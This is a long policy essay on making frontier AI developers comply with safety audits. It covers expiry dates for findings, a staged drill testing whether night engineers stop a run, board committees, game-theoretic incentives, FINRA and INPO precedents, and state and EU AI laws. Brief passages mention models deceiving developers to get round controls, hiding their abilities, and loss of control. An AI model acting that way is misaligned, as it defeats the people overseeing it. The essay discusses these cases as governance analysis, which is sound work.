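Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because developers change the model and attackers find new ways around its safeguards. They expect findings about monitoring and access controls to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions to last longest. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. At that pace, a company would release about three models between annual audits.

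A finding can become outdated even if the model stays the same. If the auditor tested Alder's model without a browser, her result doesn't cover what the model can do once it has a browser and a company credit card. A model's use can change too, as when a hospital builds a writing assistant into the software that sends out ambulances.

A finding's stated assumptions, or validity conditions, have to cover more than the model itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, its safety settings, how it reaches users, and the changes that would require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower status until the auditor had done the new review.

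They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger a review. On the hacking test with 200 tasks, the trigger could be a rise of 20 in the number of tasks solved, which an unchanged model would produce by chance only about one time in 40. Alder should compare each new version with the one the auditor tested. If it compared each version with the one before, ten updates that each added five tasks would raise the score by 50 without triggering a review.

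Expiry dates are a backstop for changes that nobody notices or reports. The periods below are illustrative.

| Subject of the finding | Expires after | Ends sooner if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | 3 months | Alder changes the model, its tools or its main use |
| Monitoring, credentials and stopping | 6 months | Alder replaces a major system or has a serious incident |
| Who decides, and who can overrule them | 12 months | Alder reorganises or changes its chief executive |

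A weakness of fixed dates is that staff may behave better when they know a review is coming. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review before a release can turn this into an advantage, because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest. But a company that reviewed its controls only before releases and after incidents could go a long time without a check, so a standard needs to require reviews on fixed dates as well.

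A release review also has to start early. The rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe give only limited assurance and take six to eight weeks. Eight weeks is about half the usual gap between releases.

### One finding, from discovery to closure

The auditor stages a severe alert at two in the morning on 12 January 2027 to check what the night engineer said in her interview. The engineer on duty rings the head of research, who is asleep, and the run continues for 71 minutes, past the standard's 30-minute limit.

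Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in which a company deletes its incident logs before investigators can use them. The entry includes a severity rating, the likely impact, a recommendation, management's response with a due date, and the person responsible. Alder's entry has the same parts, but its fault is more urgent because Alder plans to release chat and agent versions of a new model on 2 March.

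| Date in 2027 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 12 January | The staged alert exposes the fault |
| 13 January | The auditor rates it critical and tells the head of safety and the chair of the board committee, without waiting for the final report |
| 14 January | Alder bans night-time runs with tools unless a manager who is willing to stop them is in the building |
| 29 January | The head of infrastructure takes responsibility and promises a repair by 26 February |
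| 26 February | New software pauses a run after 30 minutes unless someone clears the alert. The chief executive promises in writing that nobody will suffer for stopping a run |
| 2 March | The chat version goes on sale, but the agent version waits |
| 12 March | The retest fails because the software does not pause copies at a supplier's site |
| 9 April | A second retest succeeds |
| 14 April | The board committee closes the finding and lifts the restrictions |
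| 14 July | The auditor repeats the drill without warning |

The second retest includes 300 simulated alerts and ten surprise drills with the night staff. If all 300 simulations succeed, the failure rate is probably below 1%, as with the clean sample of 300 connections. Passing all ten drills would be much weaker evidence about the staff, who could still have a failure rate of up to 26%. That uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on the chief executive's promise alone.

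A company may reach its planned release date with a repair in place that nobody has retested. Homewood and colleagues describe three policies for this case. The company can release anyway, which gives it little reason to hurry the repair. It can wait until it has fixed every fault, which lets a trivial one delay a product. Or it can wait only for faults in key areas that it named before the review. Those areas should include the ability to stop a model.

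Alder still has to work out which products the fault affects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a rule for a different audit, which tests whether researchers understand the work that AI has done for them. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on that work, and repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything. In Alder's case, the chat version has no tools and Alder can switch it off centrally. The agent version runs long tasks overnight and relies on the same duty engineers, so it has to wait.

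The agent version goes on sale on 15 April, 44 days late. If it would have earned $2 million a day, the delay costs Alder $88 million, which gives its executives a strong reason to dispute the rating. They should be able to appeal, but the restriction has to remain in force during the appeal, or Alder could appeal just to reach its release date.

### What internal audit adds

An outside auditor may not be around later to check whether a repair is on schedule. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check the company's controls and report directly to the board. According to Gomez and colleagues, internal auditors can follow a repair over time and examine very sensitive material without taking it outside the company's own security.

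Audits can also reveal when a company's practices differ from its written procedures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known flaws unpatched until attackers exploited them in 2017. At Boeing, audits of the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

The internal team that each signatory promised to form by 31 December may not count as internal audit. Its job is to monitor model safety, so it would be reviewing its own work if it also audited that monitoring. The same problem arises when a safety engineer moves into internal audit and reviews a control she designed, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period.

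Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit is independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixed arrangement the most flexible, with a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists and decides who sees the most sensitive material. A company can change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo relied entirely on an outside provider in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

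### What makes a board committee independent

The accord makes a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed, so it matters who sits on the committee and what they can do. American law on listed companies' accounts offers a tested model. Members of the audit committee can't take consulting fees from the company, and stock exchange rules generally exclude anyone who worked for it in the previous three years. The committee, rather than the chief executive, hires and pays the auditor, and it can engage its own advisers at the company's expense.

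A committee can meet all these conditions and still have little power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who repeatedly block him can expect to lose their seats.

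Alder's committee should be able to hold back the agent version on 2 March even if the chief executive wants to release it. For that, it would need the formal power to delay a release, which OpenAI gave its own safety committee in 2024. It would also need a technical adviser from outside Alder, and private meetings with both the outside auditor and the head of internal audit. Directors with most of their wealth in Alder shares would find the decision harder, so the company should pay committee members mainly in cash.

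Outsiders could judge the committee partly by its record. Alder could publish how often the committee has delayed a release or rejected a repair, and how long its members had to read the evidence. Members who received a 300-page report the evening before a vote probably relied on management's summary.

### How faults stay open

A company can avoid delaying a release by getting a fault's rating lowered. Alder's managers might argue that the stop fault is only "medium" because it has never caused a problem in a real emergency. If the auditor agreed, the fault would no longer block the release, and a director who saw only the final report would never know the rating had changed. The register of findings should therefore keep every rating a fault has had, with the name of the person who asked for each change and the reason. Some downgrades will be justified, but if 12 of 15 critical findings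 end up as medium, the committee should ask why.

Repairs can also run late without appearing to. A manager who closes 94 of 100 findings can report a 94% success rate even if the other six are critical, and can report that nothing is overdue by repeatedly moving the due dates. The committee should see the original due dates and the age of the oldest critical finding, and only the committee should be able to grant extensions. Until a law adds penalties for unrepaired faults, the main pressure on the company is the interim restriction, which could tighten automatically if a fault is still unrepaired on its original due date.

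A company can also mislead people with an honest audit. Alder could commission a three-week review of only the chat version, receive a clean opinion, and advertise that its AI is "independently audited for safety" even though the auditors never examined the agent version. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies already advertise security certificates while sharing the underlying reports only under confidentiality agreements.

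The audit contract could require any advertisement to name the system, the assurance level and the expiry date, and allow the auditor to correct a misleading claim in public. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions. A customer about to buy Alder's agent could check the tracker and find that the clean opinion covered only the chatbot.

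## Making competing companies comply without a law

Alder gave up $88 million of sales by holding back its agent until the night staff could stop it. A rival with the same fault could have launched in March anyway and taken some of Alder's customers. The accord sets no penalty for that, so without a law, something else has to make companies worse off for skipping the standard.

### A game for two companies

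Suppose Alder has one competitor, Elm, of about the same size, and each has to choose whether to comply with the standard. The table shows their yearly profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with Alder's first.

| | Elm complies | Elm skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder complies | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| Alder skips | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Two competing AI companies do better if both comply with a safety standard than if neither does, because customers trust them more and accidents are rarer. But if only one complies, the other can launch earlier and take customers from it.

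Alder doesn't control what Elm does, so it considers both possibilities. If Elm complies, Alder gets 8 by complying and 10 by skipping. If Elm skips, Alder gets 3 by complying and 5 by skipping. Alder gets 2 more by skipping either way. Elm reasons the same way, so both skip and get 5, although each would get 8 if both complied.

A penalty can change this only if its expected value is more than 2, or $200 million. The expected value is the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. If audits catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $400 million, and if they catch a quarter, $800 million.

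An audit with no penalty achieves nothing here, because even if an excellent auditor proves to Alder that Elm complies, Alder learns only that it can get a payoff of 10 by not complying itself.

Now suppose a company that skips while the other complies gets 7 instead of 10, perhaps because hospitals and banks won't buy from a company that fails its audit when they could buy from one that passed. If Elm complies, Alder gets 8 by complying and 7 by skipping, so proof of Elm's compliance is enough to make Alder comply too, without the threat of a penalty.

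Alder would still skip if it expected Elm to skip, because 5 is better than 3. Without proof, it has to guess. If *p* is the chance that Elm complies, Alder should comply when

8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

The audit therefore has to make Alder more than two-thirds sure that Elm will comply. This gets harder with more companies. If Alder has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 59%. If one careless rival is enough to take Alder's customers, that chance is too low and Alder won't comply.

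Audits without penalties can work among companies that want to comply as long as the others do, but not among companies that would rather cheat.

Repetition helps somewhat, because the companies face the same choice every year. In the original game, Alder gains 2 in the year it first skips. If an audit exposes it and Elm skips from then on, Alder gets 5 a year instead of 8. Skipping would then pay only if Alder valued a dollar of next year's profit at less than 40 cents today. A company that expects a one-year lead to decide the whole race might still skip. Elm also retaliates by dropping its own precautions, so the public would suffer for Alder's offence.

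### How companies have treated voluntary promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then scored 16 companies (the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024) using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Among the other companies that later signed the September accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%.

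The results were worst for protecting model weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports cannot add up to that.)

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and a detailed account of their security could help thieves. Some of the high scores are doubtful, since several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images although they produced neither. All 16 had published what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government. The White House had not set up any way of monitoring the commitments, so nobody can say how much the companies did in private, or how much they would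 have done anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more recent practice. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers from the companies that responded. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got an F. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, and the grades reflect its panel's opinion of what is good enough. But 35 of the indicators also appeared in the previous edition, so changes in the grades are informative. xAI fell from a D to an F, and signed the accord two months later.

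According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and adds that OpenAI cut its testing time before releases under the same pressure. One would expect these decisions from companies that fear being the only one to comply and receiving a payoff of 3.

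Companies sometimes keep expensive promises. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The index's reviewers still criticised some of its military work. In this case, the government was using its buying power against a safety limit.

Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each said they could support a slowdown or pause if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on identical and verifiable terms. A company that wants to comply if the others do would take this position, but so might one that plans not to comply, because the statement requires nothing of the company until somebody offers the proof it asked for.

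### Who could make skipping expensive

A standards body can expel a member that breaks its rules, but the company loses only the benefits of membership. A company facing expulsion from the planned Standards Authority could resign and keep selling its models. The other members would also have to vote for the expulsion, and they might hesitate because they could later be expelled themselves.

Contracts look more promising. Alder and Elm could both agree to pay a fixed sum for each breach, under a contract that takes effect only when both have signed. Each has good reason to sign, since it would then get 8 instead of 5. But the standards body would have to be willing to sue a company that funds it, and American courts generally won't enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the loss. A skipped test that hurt nobody causes little measurable loss, so a judge might well throw out a $400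 million clause. If the money were held as a deposit, the body wouldn't have to sue first, but Alder could still sue to get it back.

An insurer could refuse to cover a company that fails its audit, or charge it more. This gives the insurer leverage only if the company needs cover, and the largest companies may prefer to bear their own losses. Insurers can also pay only a limited amount. Thomas points out that the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner carries cover of $750 million to $2 billion. An AI company may expect a disaster much larger than that to bankrupt it whatever it does, so neither the premium nor the threat of a lawsuit would much affect its behaviour.

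After decades of failure, insurers that cover hacking have recently reduced their customers' risk, mostly by requiring old and simple precautions such as installing software updates promptly. An AI insurer could probably likewise require a separate credential for each run and a complete list of model copies, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a model was hiding its abilities. To strengthen insurers' position, Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require any frontier company they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

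Brundage and colleagues also want public buyers to require audits, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. Buyers could cut the payoff for skipping alone from 10 to 7, so they are perhaps the most useful of these groups. But if both companies skip, the buyers have no audited supplier and will probably waive the requirement. Private buyers also have their own competitors. A bank that rejects the best model because it lacks a certificate may lose business to a bank that doesn't require one, so the banks are in much the same position as Alder and Elm.

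Refusing to supply chips or computing would hurt a company far more than a fine, because it can't train a frontier model without them. But suppliers have little reason to refuse. Nvidia would be turning away customers, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing while building models themselves, so a refusal from one of them could look like an attack on a rival. If several suppliers agreed to refuse together, they could also run into legal limits on joint boycotts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes that governments bar countries without an internationally certified system of AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

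Investors could make their funding conditional on an audit. A fund that owns shares in several AI companies has some reason to do this, because a disaster at one company could lower the value of all of them. However, Thomas notes that a company that delays a launch for safety work risks losing the investors it needs for its next model. At the moment, investors seem more likely to punish a company that complies than one that doesn't.

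The main advantage of public ratings is that anyone can publish them without permission. But a rating doesn't bind the company, so xAI's F will hurt it only if buyers, insurers, investors or employees act on it.

### FINRA and the brokers who cannot leave

Brokerage firms compete fiercely, but FINRA can discipline them because they have no other association to join. The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* bars registered brokers from trading securities unless they belong to a registered association or trade only on an exchange of which they are members. According to Thomas, FINRA is the only such association. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion.

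FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA publishes all formal disciplinary actions in an online database, so customers can look up a broker's record (FINRA, 2025).

FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions in 2024, ordered $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, barred 182 people from the industry and expelled four firms, according to its *Key Statistics*. A law firm that counts differently found that actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, but ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the total value of the sanctions rose by 77% to $154 million.

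FINRA's fines and surrendered profits for 2024 averaged about $100,000 per action. An AI body that copied those fines would fail, because Alder gains $200 million by not complying. The sanction a large firm has to fear is expulsion, which FINRA used 19 times from 2020 to 2024.

Even FINRA can't expel a firm entirely by itself. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a broker called Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the court reasoned that virtually everyone who trades securities has to join FINRA, so expulsion from FINRA amounts to expulsion from the industry. A private body probably can't hold that power unless a government agency makes the final decision. The Yale Journal on Regulation adds that an expelled firm has to close its securities business, which a later review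 cannot undo. The Standards Authority could avoid this legal problem only because expulsion from it would not put anyone out of business.

Legal power doesn't guarantee good judgement, either. According to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026), FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud, and executives of small firms have long complained that FINRA goes after them because they can't afford to fight back. An AI body with perhaps a dozen very large members would be more likely to go easy on all of them.

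### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

No law requires companies to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so it is a closer precedent for AI companies. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. INPO reported in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) that every company running a commercial reactor in the country had belonged to it continuously since 1979.

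INPO's main tool is peer review. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits a plant and compares it with standards that are often stricter than the government's. The team gives the plant's owner a written report and a numerical rating, and INPO later checks the repairs. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind. Unlike FINRA, INPO keeps its findings on each plant confidential.

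If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, it had never needed to.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a difficult case for INPO, whose chronology of the plant's problems begins with an evaluation in December 1984. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO took its complaints to a committee of the owner's board that August. In January 1988 INPO's president strongly criticised the company's managers and their latest reorganisation plan, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The company's chief executive and its president both left within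 months. Pressure from peers may well have helped to remove them, but it was the regulator that closed the plant, more than two years after the evaluation.

Operators also have a financial reason to watch each other. The utilities' jointly owned insurer reads INPO's reports for anything that might make a member uninsurable. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires every operator to help pay for a major accident at another operator's plant, so each has a stake in the others' safety, as Reddy explains. A bad accident at one plant could also turn the public against nuclear power in general. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of the industry's transformation, Rees judged its self-regulation a surprising success.

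In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities earned more from plants that ran reliably. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A careless operator therefore had little to gain from being the only one to skip safety measures, as in the game where the company that skips alone gets 7.

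Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others thought it was too early to commit. Most had never built a reactor, so they had not yet received the benefits that keep older members loyal.

### What AI companies have in common with brokers and reactors

| Condition | Brokers | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI companies |
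| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | The law requires it | Voluntary, but every utility with a reactor belongs | Voluntary, and only three companies are planning a body |
| Government agency | The SEC approves rules and reviews expulsions | The NRC inspects plants and can close them | No federal agency enforces a common standard |
| Competition | Fierce | Weak when INPO began, because most utilities had local monopolies | Fierce |
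| Cost of another member's accident | Small for most firms | Every operator helps to pay | No shared bill |
| Number of members | More than 3,000 | 27 in 2007 | Perhaps a dozen |

AI companies are few enough to watch each other closely, and like the nuclear operators, they employ most of the people who could review a competitor's work. They also share a reputation to some extent, since the incidents at three companies brought six companies to the White House. But an AI company's customers can move to a competitor within days, so Elm might gain from an accident at Alder, whereas a utility in 1979 had little hope of winning another utility's customers.

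The government still plays some role. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release. This shows the government can take a model off the market, but it acted on national security grounds, and a good audit would not necessarily have protected the company. The NRC's role is much more predictable. When President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered an INPO for offshore drilling, its co-chairman said any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

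### The case for self-regulation and the case against

The best argument for self-regulation is that peers can learn things a regulator can't. The NRC's chairman told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". An engineer from another plant knows where people cut corners, and managers may speak more freely to somebody who can't fine them. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' expertise in a similar way.

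RAND studied seven American security regimes and warns that overly strict government requirements could slow innovation and keep out small firms. A voluntary standard can have some legal effect even if no statute mentions it, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent may ask what a reasonable developer would have done.

The argument against relying on companies to comply without a law is that self-regulation has worked best where an outside body held power over the industry. FINRA has a law and the SEC behind it, and INPO has the NRC and the insurers. Thomas thinks AI companies should write their own rules, but only if membership is compulsory and a federal agency has the final say, because otherwise a competitor can always undercut the careful companies.

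The case against relying on voluntary pressure seems stronger for the decisions that matter most. Such pressure can probably get every company to keep a list of its model copies or give each run its own credential, because these controls are cheap and customers can ask about them. It seems less likely to make a company delay a valuable model. If Alder expected to earn $2 billion by launching first and $800 million by complying, losing $300 million from buyers who objected would still leave it with $1.7 billion, more than twice what it could earn by complying.

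## Enforcing the standard by law

Unlike Alder's customers, a government with the right law can fine the company even if nobody takes their business elsewhere, and can keep a model off the market. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on frontier models, with very different penalties, but none yet contains a common standard that an auditor could apply to every company.

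### Three state laws from one template

California's governor signed the first of the state laws, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with its own law in July.

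*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the laws in California, New York and Illinois a patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common model. The texts mostly support the second view, because many definitions match almost word for word. All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put most duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table compares the duties in AGORA's archived copy of the enacted *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

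| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
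| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Registration with the state | None | Needed to operate a frontier model | Needed to operate a frontier model |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

All three laws cover internal use, so Cedar, the hypothetical company that keeps its best model in house, would have duties under each of them if it operated in those states and had enough revenue. Birch would have no duties under these laws because it trained its strong model with only 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

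The laws don't set a minimum level of safety. A company has to describe in a framework how it decides which abilities are dangerous and what it does about them, but it chooses its own criteria and precautions. It breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. If Alder's framework promises to review outgoing connections within 20 minutes and staff take 40, the state can fine it. A rival that promised to review them within a day could legally take 23 hours. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Alder to promise less.

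Singer and colleagues defend the basic approach, in which companies design their own precautions and government checks their claims, as a way to learn about the risks before fixing the rules too firmly. The public can at least see when a company weakens its framework, because the company must publish any important change and its reasons within 30 days.

The definition of a critical safety incident is a more serious weakness. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this narrowing among the changes to the bill. The break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody as far as anyone has disclosed, would probably have been reportable only under a fourth heading. This covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that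 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed almost every one of those conditions. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The audit in Illinois

The yearly audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It also fills several gaps in the September accord. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier safety, and must see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The report, signed by the lead auditor, must describe any important departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must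 publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The act bars payment that depends on the result and prohibits either side from having a "financial interest" in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". A court might have to decide whether that rule excludes a firm that sells the company's models under a large partnership.

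The audit tests compliance with the act, which mostly means compliance with the company's own framework. An auditor could therefore approve two companies with very different safety thresholds, much as under the accord. The audit requirement begins in 2028, so the first reports may not appear until late that year.

California may eventually supply some of what is missing. According to the Transparency Coalition, one of its 2026 laws calls for a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and another forbids anyone not on the state's new register from offering AI audits. Neither law requires a frontier company to hire an auditor.

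### The EU's AI Act

The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Birch would probably have these duties, because its training run was above the EU's lower compute threshold.

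The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes these powers. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and obtain access to do so, and under Article 93, it can order a company to correct a problem or withdraw the model. Article 101 sets the fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also evaluate a model before its release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

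So far the AI Office has mainly requested information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

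Its staff is small for this work. In July the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is little more than one person for each company that Mills counts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to oversee general-purpose models by 2030.

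Some Europeans also doubt that the office will use its powers firmly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted to keep a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That may be sensible in the first months, while both sides are learning what the rules mean, but companies will take the dialogue more seriously once the office has issued a fine.

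### The federal government

Congress hasn't passed a law setting safety duties for frontier models, so the federal government relies on orders and pressure. The executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Companies may feel less free to refuse voluntary requests as a result.

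The Super Intelligence Force's October instruction to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately is also hard to classify. Gold describes it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force named no penalty, so its warning presumably relies on powers the government already has, such as export controls and its choice of suppliers. Those can hurt a company badly, but its staff still wouldn't know what counts as rogue behaviour, or whether a report after two days is late. The designers of the Force's planned warning system could answer both questions by copying the 72-hour deadline from New York and Illinois and writing a broader definition of an incident.

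Two bills in Congress would create firmer duties. The FRONTIER Act, in the House, would put outside evaluators inside frontier companies. In the Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single law could combine the House bill's stronger means of finding problems with the Senate bill's stronger means of punishing them. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

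The administration has meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. After the December order, New York rewrote its act and Illinois passed its own.

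Companies have a fair argument for one national law, since auditors are scarce and 50 different audits would waste their time. The danger is that Congress cancels the state laws first and never passes a replacement. A careful federal law would override only the state rules that its own duties replace, and only once those duties take effect.

### Four ways to put law behind a private standard

Legislators probably can't update a threshold such as 87 out of 200 hacking tasks often enough by themselves. They can leave the drafting to a body such as the planned Standards Authority and give its standard legal force in one of four ways.

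The most direct way to enforce the standard is to adopt it by reference, so that the law orders companies to follow a named document. American states do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. The main objection is that AI companies with seats on a standards body would be writing binding law for themselves and their competitors. If the law automatically adopted every future edition, a private body would also be using public power without a government decision, which is the problem that the broker Alpine exposed at FINRA. But if the law adopts only one specific edition, the numbers in it soon become outdated.

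A reasonable response is to have a government agency approve each edition of the standard after public comment. The agency could approve changes to the numerical annex faster, perhaps within 30 days. It would need enough technical staff to notice when a number is too weak, which is partly why the size of the AI Office matters. The standard should also be free to read.

A softer method is to presume that a company complies with the law if it meets the standard. The company can take a different approach, but then it has to prove that its approach works. The EU does this with its official technical standards, although the ones for general-purpose models don't exist yet. The state laws contain a version of this too. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule or guidance document in place of their own incident reporting, and Illinois can accept it in place of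 its whole act if the federal rule or document also requires equivalent audits.

A private standard alone wouldn't qualify in any of the three states. But if NIST turned it into federal guidance, companies might be able to meet several states' requirements at once.

Critics of such presumptions worry that companies will do the minimum and use their certificates to fend off the regulator. The presumption should therefore be rebuttable, so that a regulator with evidence of danger can still act against a certified company. The states also have two useful safeguards. A company that chooses the federal route and fails to meet its terms breaks state law, and the state must stop accepting a federal document that no longer meets its conditions.

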